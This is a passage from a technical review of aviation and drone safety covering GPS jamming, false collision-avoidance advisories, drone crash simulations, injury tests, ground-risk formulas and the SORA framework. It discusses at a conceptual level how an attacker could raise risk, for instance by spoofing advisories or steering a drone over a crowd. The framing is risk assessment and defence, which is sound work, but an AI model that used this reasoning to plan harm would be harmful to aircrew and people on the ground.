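The jamming was partly a safety measure. Some tests at White Sands use false GPS signals, and, according to the UT Austin laboratory, the Army placed jammers around the edge of the range to drown these out before they could mislead civilian aircraft. This makes some sense, because a crew is more likely to notice that it has lost GPS than that its GPS position is false. Todd Humphreys, who works at the laboratory and has taken part in tests at White Sands, told Responsible Statecraft that testing raises the risk to aviation in the short term, but that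 not testing would raise it in the long term, because aircraft need receivers that resist jamming and spoofing.

### A drone crash during jamming

Interference is suspected in few publicly known drone crashes that hurt people. The best known is the crash of a Schiebel S-100, an unmanned helicopter, near Incheon, South Korea, in May 2012. The aircraft hit its control vehicle, killing an engineer and injuring two other people. Press reports linked the crash to North Korean GPS jamming, which was affecting aircraft and ships in the area at the time.

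Cox's point about the medical aircraft applies here too. A drone that loses GPS should hold its attitude and height with its other sensors while the operator takes over, so jamming alone is rarely a full explanation. Something in the design, the settings or the operator's response must also go wrong. Press reports are weak evidence of how much each contributed. The case does show that the crew standing next to an unmanned aircraft are the most exposed when it goes out of control early in a flight.

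### Gaps in the incident records

The Washington alerts became known because many crews got the same false RA in the same place within a few hours. A single false RA would be hard to notice among the many that crews receive. Hoag and Sirigu counted more than 5,000 RAs worldwide in February 2025, two thirds of which required the crew to change course vertically. Wise reports that crews landing at New York's Kennedy airport also received RAs with no traffic in sight in December 2024. Those RAs seem to have no public explanation.

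Other attacks would leave even less trace. Aircraft do not broadcast traffic advisories, and pilots need not report them. A command that suppresses RAs produces no RA message, so investigators would learn of it only if a crew noticed the mode change or a collision followed. The record is therefore biased towards strong, prolonged interference that affects many aircraft at once, which careless or military transmitters tend to produce. A careful attacker with a single target would try to keep the interference weak, brief and limited to that aircraft.

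Drone records are even poorer. A hobby drone's drift into a tree is seldom investigated, and the owner may never learn whether interference, wind or a flat battery caused it. Military secrecy also limits what the public knows. When an MQ-9 drone crashed during testing near Syracuse, New York, in 2020, officials did not tell the public for more than a year, according to Responsible Statecraft.

None of the incidents described here involved an adversarial perturbation of a neural network. TCAS II follows rules that engineers wrote, and the New Mexico crew lost its GPS signal. Investigators do not appear to have publicly confirmed that such a perturbation caused any aircraft or drone accident. This is unsurprising for airliners, because no certified collision-avoidance system in service uses a neural network.

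The absence of confirmed cases is weaker evidence for drones. Some commercial drones probably use neural networks to recognise people and obstacles, and FlyTrap showed that a printed pattern can bring down drones already on sale. An investigator could confirm such a case after a crash only with the camera images, the exact version of the software and a way to rerun it on those images. Accident reports on small drones rarely include any of these, so investigators would most likely record a crash caused by a perturbed network as a loss of control with no known cause.

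## Crash tests and accident records of damage and injury

A drone does the same damage whether an attacker, a software fault or a careless pilot caused the collision. Research on crashes therefore applies to attacks, although few of the researchers were studying attacks. Most of this research concerns drones that hit aircraft or people. Collisions between two larger aircraft are usually deadly. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

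### Drones that hit an airframe

Most of the evidence comes from ASSURE, a group of universities that studies drones for the FAA. *UAS Airborne Collision Severity Evaluation* (Gomez, Olivares and colleagues, 2019) summarises the group's first study, which simulated more than 140 collisions. In the simulations, a 1.2-kilogram quadcopter modelled on the DJI Phantom and a 1.8-kilogram fixed-wing drone struck the wings, tails and windshields of a business jet and of an airliner similar to a Boeing 737 or Airbus A320. The team fired motors and batteries at metal panels to check the computer models, but did not fire a whole drone at a whole aircraft.

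They graded the damage on four levels:

- Level 1: none, or a small dent
- Level 2: extensive dents and some bent internal structure, but no break in the skin
- Level 3: broken skin, with at least one part of the drone getting through
- Level 4: the drone enters the airframe and damages its primary structure

The baseline speed was 250 knots. *Weighing the Damages* (Werfelman, 2017) explains that the team assumed an airliner was flying near an airport at about 208 knots and a drone was flying straight at it. This is close to a worst case at low altitude, since the impact would be slower if the airliner caught the drone from behind.

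For comparison, the team replaced the drone with a bird of equal mass. Each cell below gives the damage level for the airliner, then for the business jet.

| Object | Vertical tail | Horizontal tail | Wing | Windshield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, 1.2 kg | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 |
| Bird, 1.2 kg | 3 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 |
| Drone, 1.8 kg | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| Bird, 1.8 kg | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 |

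No bird did more damage than the drone of the same mass, and the difference was largest at the horizontal tail.

Speed matters more than mass because of the formula for kinetic energy, the energy an object has through its motion:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

A 1.2-kilogram drone hits with about 1,900 joules of energy at 110 knots, 9,900 joules at 250 knots and 21,000 joules at 365 knots. At minimum landing speeds (87 knots for the business jet and 110 for the airliner), neither drone caused more than Level 2 damage. At cruising speeds the damage was worse in every case, but small drones rarely fly where airliners cruise.

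### Why a drone does more damage than a bird

A drone does more damage than a bird of equal mass and speed, although both have the same energy, because its motors, camera and battery are hard and compact. Each of these parts concentrates its share of the load on a small patch of the aircraft's skin, which may tear before the surrounding structure can take up any of the force. A bird is soft and mostly water, so at these speeds it spreads out against the surface and distributes the load over a wide area. In the physical tests, a drone motor at 250 knots went through an aluminium panel 1.6 millimetres thick.

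The arrangement of a drone's parts also affects how much damage it does. Gomez and colleagues found that critical damage occurred when most of the heavy parts were in line with the direction of impact, so that they hit the same spot one after another. This probably explains why two drones of the same mass damaged the business jet's windshield differently. The 1.8-kilogram drone in the table, apparently an enlarged quadcopter, caused only Level 2 damage, whereas Werfelman reports a high level of damage from the fixed-wing drone. Manufacturers could reduce the harm by spreading heavy parts out and putting softer material in front of them.

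The study does not show that Level 4 damage would cause the loss of the aircraft. The FAA told Werfelman that the research had not examined how the damage would affect the flight. Airliner tails must withstand an 8-pound bird, three times the mass of the smaller drone, and the aircraft passes if it can still land safely, even with damage. The simulations do show that certification for bird strikes is weak evidence of how well an aircraft would withstand a drone strike.

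ASSURE's later *Airborne Collision Severity Evaluation* calculated the airflow around a large airliner and found that it would not push a small drone far enough to prevent an impact at any of the three places examined.

The battery could also start a fire if it ends up inside the airframe. In the physical tests, partly damaged batteries gave off heat and sparks, while completely destroyed ones did not. Of the 16 places where the quadcopter hit the airliner, three had a fire risk, all on the horizontal tail. The study's summary, which Werfelman quotes, associates the risk with slow impacts around take-off and landing, since fast ones usually destroy the battery. The other results only partly agree with this. At the lowest landing speeds the drone did not break the skin, and one of the three impacts with a fire risk, which Gomez and colleagues illustrate, was at 250 knots.

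### Drones that enter an engine

Inside an engine, the speed of the fan matters more than the speed of the aircraft. D'Souza, Olivares and Arterburn (2022), in *Task A17*, simulated the same quadcopter entering a fan 62 inches across with 24 titanium blades. At 5,175 revolutions per minute, the blade tips move at about 430 metres per second, more than three times the baseline speed for the airframe collisions. Halfway between the tips and the centre, the blades move at half that speed and hit with a quarter of the energy.

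The team compared the results with the loss of a whole blade, because engine manufacturers must already show that an engine can contain a lost blade and shut down safely. On the team's damage index, one missing blade adds about 0.042, and the bent blades beside it add a small amount.

| Simulated event | Damage index | Average force on the fan disk |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of one blade, full fan speed | 0.0451 | 898 kilonewtons |
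| Drone at the blade tips, slow entry, full fan speed | 0.0018 | 185 kilonewtons |
| Drone at the blade tips, fast entry, full fan speed | 0.0011 | 287 kilonewtons |
| Bird of equal mass, fast entry, full fan speed | 0.0007 | 295 kilonewtons |
| Drone at the blade tips, slow entry, low fan speed | 0.00002 | 38 kilonewtons |

Cutting the fan speed reduced the damage almost eightyfold. A drone is therefore most dangerous to an engine at take-off, when the fan turns fastest, and does little damage on approach. At full fan speed, a drone that entered slowly did more damage than one that entered quickly, because it took longer to pass through and more blades hit it. The bird did less damage than the drone but put a similar force on the disk.

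In all the drone cases, the damage was much less severe than the loss of a blade. But D'Souza and colleagues warn that their software does not calculate how a crack grows after the impact, so a damaged blade might break later. They also left out the compressor and everything else behind the fan.

A live test has since shown that the first warning was justified. For ASSURE's *Task A43* (2025), researchers fired a DJI Phantom 3 into a CFM56-7B, an engine used on the Boeing 737, while it ran at take-off conditions. The simulation predicted a large crack in one blade, but in the real engine the upper part of that blade broke off. There was also an explosion that the simulation did not reproduce, and the blades rubbed severely against the casing. The overall damage level was the same in both, and the team concluded that its method was valid. That seems fair for fan damage, but one test with one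 drone and one engine leaves the later stages of such an accident largely unexplored.

Even in a contained failure, the aircraft loses one engine. An airliner can continue a take-off after losing one, and crews train for it. The comparison with a lost blade is less reassuring if a group of drones could hit both engines.

### Strikes that investigators have confirmed

On 9 January 2025, a drone hit a Canadian "Super Scooper" aircraft that was fighting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles with two crew members aboard. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025), the operator had flown the drone more than 1.5 miles from a car park, in airspace closed to drones, and had lost sight of it. The drone made a hole about 3 by 6 inches in the aircraft's left wing. Maintenance staff found the hole after the aircraft landed, and the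 repairs cost at least $65,169.

AIN (2025) reports that the drone was a DJI Mini 3 Pro and that it also damaged the structure inside the wing. That model weighs about 250 grams, a fifth of the mass of the smallest drone in ASSURE's study. Gomez and colleagues had noted that lighter drones still needed investigation. The accident shows that a drone this light can do more than dent a wing, but one accident does not establish a threshold, especially on an aircraft that differs from the simulated jets. The damage also kept the aircraft out of service for at least three days during a major fire.

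Such cases are uncommon. Werfelman cites a database with 17 collisions between 1997 and 2017, most of which caused little or no damage to the crewed aircraft. The exceptions were a motor glider lost with both people aboard in 1997 and two aircraft substantially damaged, one in 2010 and one in 2011. The glider accident predates consumer quadcopters, and the drone in the 2011 case was a military one many times heavier than a Phantom, so these cases are weak evidence about the drones now on sale.

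Commercial UAV News, a drone industry trade publication, describes confirmed strikes on US commercial aircraft as extraordinarily rare. Its two examples, neither of them an airliner, are an Army Black Hawk in 2017 and a small Robinson helicopter in 2023. Both had minor damage. In Canada, a drone hit the wing of a Beechcraft King Air in October 2017, according to Aviation Today's *ASSURE Quadcopter Wing Impact* (2017). Helicopters and small aircraft spend more of their time at the heights where drones fly, and ASSURE has since extended its simulations to both.

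### The JetBlue report and other suspected strikes

Pilots also report drone strikes for which inspectors find no evidence. On 29 June 2026, the crew of JetBlue Flight 948, an Airbus A321 approaching New York's Kennedy airport, told the tower that a drone had hit them just above the cockpit at about 3,000 feet. The aircraft landed normally a few minutes later, and inspectors found no damage. Skores and Muntean (2026), in *Preliminary investigation finds no sign JetBlue plane landing at JFK hit a drone*, cite an unnamed source who knew the preliminary findings and said that the aircraft had not hit a drone. Investigators had found no evidence of one at that place, height and time.

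The FAA's investigation was still open at that point. Commercial UAV News reports that the event did not qualify for an NTSB investigation, so a detailed public account may never appear. A strike remains very unlikely, because a hard object that hits an aluminium fuselage at approach speed should leave a mark. The crew may have seen a bird or a balloon pass very close.

First reports of a drone strike are weak evidence until someone has inspected the aircraft. A United crew reported a possible strike at 3,000 feet near San Diego in April 2026, but the airline found no damage, according to NTD's *United Airlines Pilot Reports Possible Drone Hit Near San Diego International Airport* (2026). In 2016, a British Airways pilot reported a collision at Heathrow that the UK transport secretary later said "was not a drone incident" (Vanian, 2016).

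### What near-miss counts can support

The Associated Press analysed a decade of reports from the 30 busiest US airports and found that drones accounted for 122 of 240 near midair collisions involving passenger aircraft, according to The Independent's *US airports face an increasing collision risk as drone use spikes*. In the most recent year analysed, their share was almost two thirds.

Pilots and other aviation workers submit the reports to a NASA database voluntarily, so the true number of close encounters may be much higher. It may also be lower, because a pilot has a second or two to identify a small object and judge its distance. For example, a 35-centimetre-wide quadcopter at 100 metres looks as large as a one-metre balloon at nearly 300 metres. The reported encounters also may not meet the definition of an NMAC used in collision-avoidance studies, which depends on measured distances.

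The share is even harder to interpret than the count. It can rise because drones come close more often or because other aircraft do so less often. It was last this high in 2020, when the pandemic had greatly reduced other air traffic. A rate per flight would be more useful for estimating risk, although missing and mistaken reports would affect it too.

The FAA collects many more sightings, including reports from the public. Commercial UAV News puts the total at 1,500 to 2,000 a year and considers most of them mistaken or harmless, but it gives no count to support this, and the industry has an interest in that conclusion. Neither set of figures measures attacks. A sighting does not show what the operator intended, and when the authorities found the operator, as in the Los Angeles case, the cause was usually carelessness.

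TCAS II would not have helped in most of these encounters. US rules require drones above 250 grams to broadcast an identity and position, but the signal is meant for receivers on the ground, and TCAS II cannot interrogate it.

### The energy of a falling drone

People on the ground face much lower impact speeds than aircraft do, but they have no metal skin. The energy depends on how fast the drone is falling, and air resistance limits that speed. A falling object stops accelerating when the drag on it equals its weight, at

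$$v_{\text{terminal}} = \sqrt{\frac{2mg}{\rho C A}}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $\rho$ the density of the air, $A$ the area the drone presents to the air and $C$ a number that depends on its shape.

A small quadcopter is light for its size. Suppose one with a mass of 1.2 kilograms reaches 18 metres per second:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.2 \times 18^2 \approx 190 \text{ joules}$$

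Falling 60 metres without air resistance, it would land with about 700 joules, so drag removes almost three quarters of the energy. A large delivery drone may weigh 36 kilograms. If it hits the ground at 30 metres per second, then

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 36 \times 30^2 = 16{,}200 \text{ joules}$$

The delivery drone has 30 times the mass but about 85 times the energy. Heavier drones tend to fall faster because mass grows more quickly than area. Doubling every dimension of a drone multiplies its mass by eight and its area by four, so its terminal speed rises by about 40% and its energy at that speed rises by a factor of 16.

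This calculation is almost enough to judge the danger from the large drone, because no part of the body can safely take a direct hit of that energy. The small drone could cause a bruise or a fractured skull, and researchers need impact tests to tell which is more likely.

### Tests with dummies and cadavers

*UAS Ground Collision Severity Evaluation* (Arterburn, Ewing and colleagues, 2017), ASSURE's first report on injuries, drew on more than 300 publications from fields such as car safety, batteries and toy standards. The FAA's summary of the work distinguishes blunt-force injuries, cuts and penetrating wounds, and identifies blunt force as the main cause of deaths. The team also compared drones with blocks of wood and steel, and the related *UAS Characteristics White Paper* (2017) includes the results. When a drone hits someone, its plastic arms and shell bend and break, which uses up energy,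 whereas wood and steel keep their shape and pass most of their energy to the person. Rules based on falling debris had therefore overestimated the danger from small drones.

To turn a measured impact into a likely injury, researchers use the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which rates injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (usually fatal). AIS 2 is moderate and AIS 3 serious. For the head, they often start with the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), a measure from car crash tests:

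$$\text{HIC} = \max_{t_1,t_2}\,(t_2-t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2} a(t)\,dt\right]^{2.5}$$

Here $a(t)$ is the acceleration of the head in multiples of gravity, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ mark the worst part of the impact. Because of the exponent, a short, hard blow scores much higher than a longer, softer one that brings the head to the same speed. A rigid object that accelerates the head at 100 g for 5 milliseconds gives an HIC of 500, while a softer object that accelerates it at 50 g for 10 milliseconds gives an HIC of only 177.

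Kinetic energy alone predicts injury poorly, partly because it describes the drone before impact, while the injury depends on how much of that energy reaches the body, how quickly and over what area. A drone that glances off a shoulder may keep most of its energy, but one that hits the skull motor first can concentrate it on a few square centimetres.

In *Ranges of Injury Risk Associated with Impact from Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Campolettano, Bland and colleagues (2017) flew three drones, weighing 1.2 to 11 kilograms, into a crash-test dummy and also dropped them onto it. The estimated risk of an injury of AIS 3 or worse never exceeded 11.6% in the flying impacts, but it exceeded 50% in several of the falling ones. The risk rose with mass, and the team considered the larger models unsafe to fly over people.

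A dummy measures forces, which researchers convert into injury risks using curves derived mainly from car crashes. Stark, Willis and colleagues (2019), in *Human Response and Injury Resulting from Head Impacts with Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, tested those curves by launching drones at the heads of donated cadavers at up to 22 metres per second. The 35 impacts caused one injury of AIS 2 or worse, a 13-centimetre skull fracture from a Phantom 3. The curves had predicted more injuries, so the risk percentages from the dummy tests are probably too high, at least for small drones.

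The cadaver tests cannot reveal a concussion, because that shows only in a living brain. In 2015, a drone weighing about a kilogram hit a building during a parade in Seattle, then fell on a woman and knocked her unconscious. A cadaver might not have shown that injury. The tests also covered only adult heads, and a child's head and chest are more vulnerable.

### Blades, batteries and parachutes

Propeller cuts depend very little on the energy of the whole drone. A 12-centimetre blade turning 6,000 times a minute has a tip speed of about 75 metres per second, even when the drone is hovering. In 2015, a toddler in Stourport, England, lost an eye after the propeller of a small drone cut it. The operator, a family friend, had lost control near a tree. Guards around the blades reduce this danger but add weight and shorten flight time. Software that stops the motors on contact can also help, but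 stopping them too early makes the drone fall.

A drone's battery can injure people after the impact. A fall to the ground is more likely than a 250-knot collision to leave the battery only partly damaged and still able to give off heat and sparks. An otherwise harmless fall could start a fire if a bystander picks up the drone or if it lands in dry grass or on a roof.

A parachute reduces the energy more than any change to the shell could. If it slows the 36-kilogram drone from 30 to 5 metres per second, the energy drops from 16,200 to 450 joules. But the parachute needs enough height to open, and wind may carry the drone into a road or a crowd. The parachute can also fail. In May 2019, a delivery drone of about 10 kilograms that carried medical samples for Swiss Post came down in Zurich, near a group of young children. Its parachute had opened, but the line connecting it to the drone had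 torn.

If the parachute's trigger relies on the drone's estimate of its own motion, an error in that estimate could stop the parachute from opening when it should. An independent sensor with its own power supply would avoid this and would also work after an attack on the main computer.

### Accidents with people below

On 21 December 2024, several drones collided and fell during a holiday light show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. One hit a seven-year-old boy in the chest, and he needed heart surgery. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the planned flight paths were misaligned by seven degrees, and a file with launch settings had not reached all the drones. These preparation errors gave the drones conflicting instructions, which each drone followed with no apparent interference.

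The accident shows a weakness in the injury research, which has concentrated on head injuries. It also shows that a small position error can make a safety margin inadequate. A rotation of seven degrees moves a drone 12 metres sideways if it is 100 metres from the point of rotation. Falsified position data could have a similar effect, so the distance between a drone show and its audience should allow for position errors as well as for falling drones.

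Delivery drones fly over homes, and Amazon's MK30 weighs about 36 kilograms. Two MK30s crashed at a test site in Pendleton, Oregon, in December 2024. Bloomberg reported in 2025, from NTSB records, that light rain had caused errors in the readings from their lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A software update had made the system more susceptible to such errors. The software wrongly registered the drones as landed and switched off their motors about 60 metres above the ground. The MK30 lacked the switches that an earlier model used to detect contact with the ground. Amazon changed the software and disputed that the switches would have prevented the crashes.

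These crashes show that a false landing detection can bring down an otherwise working drone. Requiring a second kind of evidence, such as air pressure or a contact switch, before the motors stop in flight would protect against errors caused by both rain and interference.

In October 2025, two MK30 drones on delivery flights hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other. Neither hit anyone. The repetition is worrying because drones that run identical software in the same conditions may make the same mistake, and an input that deceives one drone in a fleet may well deceive the rest. Estimates of ground risk that treat each flight as independent would not account for these shared failures.

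## Calculating the risk when inputs may be hostile

Crash tests and accident records show how much harm a collision or a falling drone can do. To calculate the risk, engineers also need to know how often these events will happen. Their methods suit unplanned events such as engine failures and pilot carelessness. Several of the standard calculations underestimate the risk when an attacker chooses the time, place and aircraft.

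### Encounter models and the risk ratio

Midair collisions are too rare for engineers to judge a collision-avoidance system by counting them, so they draw random encounters from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move when they come close to each other. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2008) built the US model for encounters in which air traffic control would probably have intervened beforehand. According to *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022), the data for this model came from nine months of radar recordings over much of the continental United States. The laboratory built separate models for other cases, such as intruders without transponders.

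A computer simulates each encounter with and without the collision-avoidance system and counts the near mid-air collisions (NMACs). To test version 7.1 of TCAS II, MIT Lincoln Laboratory sampled 500,000 encounters and varied which aircraft had the system and how the pilots responded. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* compares ACAS Xa with TCAS II in encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, using a version of the US model adapted to European traffic.

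*Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023), which uses the risk ratio $R$ to study pilots who avoid each other by eye, separates the NMACs that remain into two groups:

$$R = \frac{N_{\text{unresolved}} + N_{\text{induced}}}{N_{\text{without system}}}$$

An unresolved near mid-air collision (NMAC) is one that would have happened without the system and that the system failed to prevent. An induced NMAC happens only because the system made an aircraft manoeuvre. Suppose 1,000 simulated encounters end in an NMAC without the system. With the system, 40 of those still do, and so do 10 encounters that were safe without it. The risk ratio is 0.04 (unresolved) + 0.01 (induced) = 0.05.

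The distinction between unresolved and induced NMACs matters for security because suppressing an advisory leaves an NMAC unresolved, while a false advisory can induce one. Some test sets can only reveal unresolved NMACs. All 1,000 encounters in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) end in an NMAC if nobody manoeuvres, so none can produce an induced NMAC, and the risk ratio cannot exceed 1 however badly the system performs.

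Published risk ratios are hard to compare. The FAA's studies put the ratio for TCAS II below 0.1. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), a study of air taxis, uses 0.005 for ACAS X, but as a model input rather than a result, and for collisions rather than NMACs. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, puts the chance that an NMAC is also a collision below 0.1. That estimate may be too low for an attack, since an attacker who keeps adjusting a false signal might bring two aircraft closer together than chance would.

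The result also depends on how the simulated pilots behave. Londner and Moss, in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, warn that models which treat all encounters alike can underestimate the risk in those where pilots are less likely to respond. An attack could create many such encounters, because most of the pilots in the flight-simulator study turned off RAs after several false ones. If one crew in five had done so, and nothing else protected them, a risk ratio of 0.05 would rise to

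$$0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.24$$

even after the attacker had stopped transmitting.

### When an attacker interferes with some encounters

Let $q$ be the share of encounters that an attacker interferes with, $R_0$ the risk ratio in normal encounters and $R_a$ the ratio in attacked ones. The overall ratio is

$$R = (1-q)R_0 + qR_a$$

Suppose $R_0$ is 0.05. If the attacker only suppresses advisories, $R_a$ is 1, because the aircraft is as safe as one without the system. If the attacker uses false advisories to cause NMACs, suppose $R_a$ is 2, so attacked encounters end in an NMAC twice as often as they would without the system.

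| Share of encounters attacked | Ratio, suppressed advisories ($R_a$ = 1) | Ratio, false advisories ($R_a$ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1% | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| 10% | 0.145 | 0.245 |
| 49% | 0.516 | 1.006 |
| all | 1.000 | 2.000 |

With false advisories, the system stops helping when

$$q = \frac{1 - R_0}{R_a - R_0} = \frac{0.95}{1.95} \approx 0.49$$

An attacker would have to interfere with almost half of all encounters before airlines would be better off without the system. This is a strong reason not to switch off collision avoidance across a whole fleet because of a few attacks. But the remaining risk doubles when $q$ reaches only 2.6%, so an attack can do considerable harm long before that point.

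The value of 2 is a guess. None of the attack experiments on TCAS II or ACAS X measured $R_a$.

The formula also assumes that, without the system, attacked encounters would be no more dangerous than the others. If an attacker selects the dangerous ones, $q$ has to be the attacked encounters' share of the NMACs that would happen without the system. For example, if an attacker interferes with 1% of encounters but these account for 20% of those NMACs, the overall ratio is 0.44 instead of 0.07.

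Encounter models can understate the risk of an attack in the same way. Because most encounters are harmless, engineers often sample the dangerous ones more frequently and give each a lower weight. If they sample a dangerous geometry ten times as often as it occurs in real traffic, each example counts for a tenth. These weights are correct for encounters that happen by chance. But a hostile pilot, or an attacker who waits for the right geometry, can cause a rare encounter on purpose, and its weight is then too low.

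### Encounters that would not have happened

A risk ratio compares what happens with and without the system in the same encounters. But a false intruder can trigger an RA when no other aircraft is near enough to be a threat, and such a flight is not in the encounter model at all. To include it, the calculation has to count NMACs per flight hour:

$$\text{NMACs per flight hour} = E\,R + F\,h$$

Here $E$ is the rate of NMACs without the system, $F$ is the number of false RAs per flight hour in otherwise safe flight, and $h$ is the probability that a false RA leads to an NMAC with another aircraft.

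This example assumes that $E$ is 1 in 100,000 flight hours, $R$ is 0.05 and $h$ is 1 in 1,000. The system then prevents 9.5 NMACs per million flight hours and leaves 0.5. False RAs would double the remaining risk if they occurred once every 2,000 flight hours, and would cancel the system's benefit if they occurred about once every 105 flight hours.

False RAs are unlikely to reach one per 105 flight hours across a national airspace, but they might at a single airport for a short time. At Washington in March 2025, eight crews reported RAs within three hours. The rate would have been below one per 105 flight hours only if more than about 280 aircraft had been on approach at once throughout that period. If the assumed value of $h$ is anywhere near right, the system may have done more harm than good during those hours, and an annual average would hide this.

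The value of $h$ is the weakest part of the calculation. It can't be estimated from a model with only two aircraft, because the scenario involves the aircraft under attack, the false intruder it avoids and a real aircraft it might hit. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has already extended its model to encounters with several aircraft, after finding in radar data that these were more common than expected. Researchers could replace one of the aircraft in such an encounter with a false intruder and count the NMACs between the real ones. This would give an estimate of $h$ for different kinds of airspace, and $h$ would probably be much higher in a holding stack than over open country.

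### Expected deaths on the ground

For a falling drone, the usual measure is the expected number of deaths per flight hour:

$$D = \lambda \times \rho \times A \times p$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of crashes per flight hour, $\rho$ the number of people per unit area, $A$ the area the drone strikes and $p$ the probability that a person in that area dies. Jiang, Blom and Rattanagraikanakorn (2024), in *Enhancing safety feedback to the design of small, unmanned aircraft*, describe this as the common model, with one more factor for the share of people whom buildings or vehicles protect.

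Every input in the following example is an assumption.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Crash rate | 10⁻⁴ per flight hour |
| People below | 1,000 per square kilometre, all outdoors |
| Area struck | 10 square metres |
| Probability of death if struck | 0.3 |

A square kilometre is a million square metres, so there are 0.001 people per square metre, and

$$D = 10^{-4} \times 0.001 \times 10 \times 0.3 = 3 \times 10^{-7}$$

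or three deaths in 10 million flight hours.

If an attack brings the drone down, the crash rate no longer matters, and the expected number of deaths is 0.001 × 10 × 0.3 = 0.003. Over an outdoor crowd of 50,000 people per square kilometre, it is 0.15, which is 50 times higher. Accidents happen over crowds only in proportion to how often drones fly there, but an attacker may choose to bring a drone down over one.

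Shelter makes the difference larger. If buildings protected 80% of the people in the first case, a crash there would cause 0.0006 expected deaths, and a crash into the crowd would cause 250 times as many. Jiang and colleagues list three ways to reduce ground risk: fewer crashes, safer designs, and routes that avoid populated areas. An attacker who can steer the drone undoes the benefit of the route, but a design that does less damage on impact still helps wherever the drone comes down.

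The last two inputs are uncertain even without an attacker. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, describes the area struck, or critical area, as the places where a standing person would expect to be hit, and includes what happens after the first impact. An industry commenter in EASA's consultation complained that the agency's calculator gives less than 8 square metres for a drone 1.00 metre across and more than 8 for one of 1.01 metres. The assumed 10 square metres is therefore reasonable for a drone about 1 metre across. Simpler models give much smaller areas. For a 1.2-kilogram quadcopter, Jiang and colleagues describe one model that counts only the drone's outline and gives about 0.06 square metres, and another based on its mass that gives 0.24.

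Estimates of the probability of death vary just as much. One widely used curve comes from military data on injuries caused by blast and debris. For impact energy $E$ in joules, it gives

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln E - \ln a}{b}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a blow to the head, $a$ is 74.8 and $b$ is 0.2802. The quadcopter lands with about 190 joules, so the curve predicts death in more than 99.9% of head impacts. Yet the cadaver tests, with drones up to this energy and beyond, produced one skull fracture in 35 impacts. The assumed 0.3 is probably much too high for a small quadcopter and too low for a 36-kilogram delivery drone.

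Jiang and colleagues also point out that multiplying $A$ by a probability measured for a direct hit on the head assumes the drone hits everyone in the area squarely, when many would get only a glancing blow. They propose estimating the two factors together by simulating impacts at different distances from the person's centre.

### How SORA sets the required level of assurance

Many regulators assess drone flights with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which uses tables to apply reasoning similar to a calculation of expected deaths. Regulators rarely ask operators for the calculation itself. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, develops SORA for flights that are riskier than ordinary hobby flying but do not need full aircraft certification.

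JARUS (2024) released SORA 2.5, and EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) adopted it for the EU in September 2025. Norway accepted applications under version 2.0 until the end of March 2026, according to Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025). Britain has its own edition, UK SORA, and its latest guidance took effect on 1 October 2026, according to sUAS News' *Navigating UK SORA* (2026).

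EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets a safety target for drones of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For midair collisions with crewed aircraft, the target is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours in uncontrolled airspace and one per billion in controlled airspace. EASA chose these targets so that drones would pose no greater risk to people not involved in the flight than crewed aviation does.

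The operator first finds the ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size and top speed and on the highest population density below the planned flight and its safety buffer. Measures such as a parachute can lower it. The air risk class runs from a, where crewed aircraft are almost never present, to d, where they are common. Together the two classes determine the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), from I to VI. For a drone up to a metre across with a top speed of 25 metres per second, in air risk class b and with no measures to reduce the risk, the tables give these results:

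| People below, per square kilometre | Ground risk class | SAIL |
|---|---|---|
| none except those involved | 1 | II |
| fewer than 50 | 3 | II |
| fewer than 5,000 | 5 | IV |
| fewer than 50,000 | 6 | V |
| more than 50,000 | 7 | VI |

The SAIL sets how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives on matters such as maintenance, crew training, the radio link and the drone's design. Up to SAIL III, the authority may accept the designer's own statement about the design. At SAIL IV, EASA must verify the design, and at SAIL V and VI, the drone must have a type certificate, the approval that crewed aircraft types need.

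SORA 2.5 is already used for deliveries over towns. In July 2026, BCN Drone Center announced Spain's first SAIL III authorisation, for urban flights beyond the pilot's sight, after nearly a year of work with the regulator and the manufacturer (sUAS News, *BCN Drone Center Secures Spain's First SAIL III Authorization*, 2026). A drone like the one in the table could reach SAIL III over a suburb if the operator shows that most people there are under cover, which lowers its ground risk class by at least one.

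The same drone would need SAIL VI to fly above a dense crowd. An attacker who diverts it from the suburb to a crowd therefore creates a flight that the regulator would not have approved with the level of evidence required for the suburb.

### Deliberate interference under SORA

The main SORA method excludes security. EASA notes that national authorities may consider cybersecurity as a separate kind of harm, but the SORA risk classes describe accidents.

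This affects the calculation for drones that fly away. SORA requires operators to consider the land around the planned area, out to the distance the drone could cover in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres. EASA assumes the direction and duration of a fly-away are random, so it uses the average population density of that land, whereas within the planned area it uses the highest.

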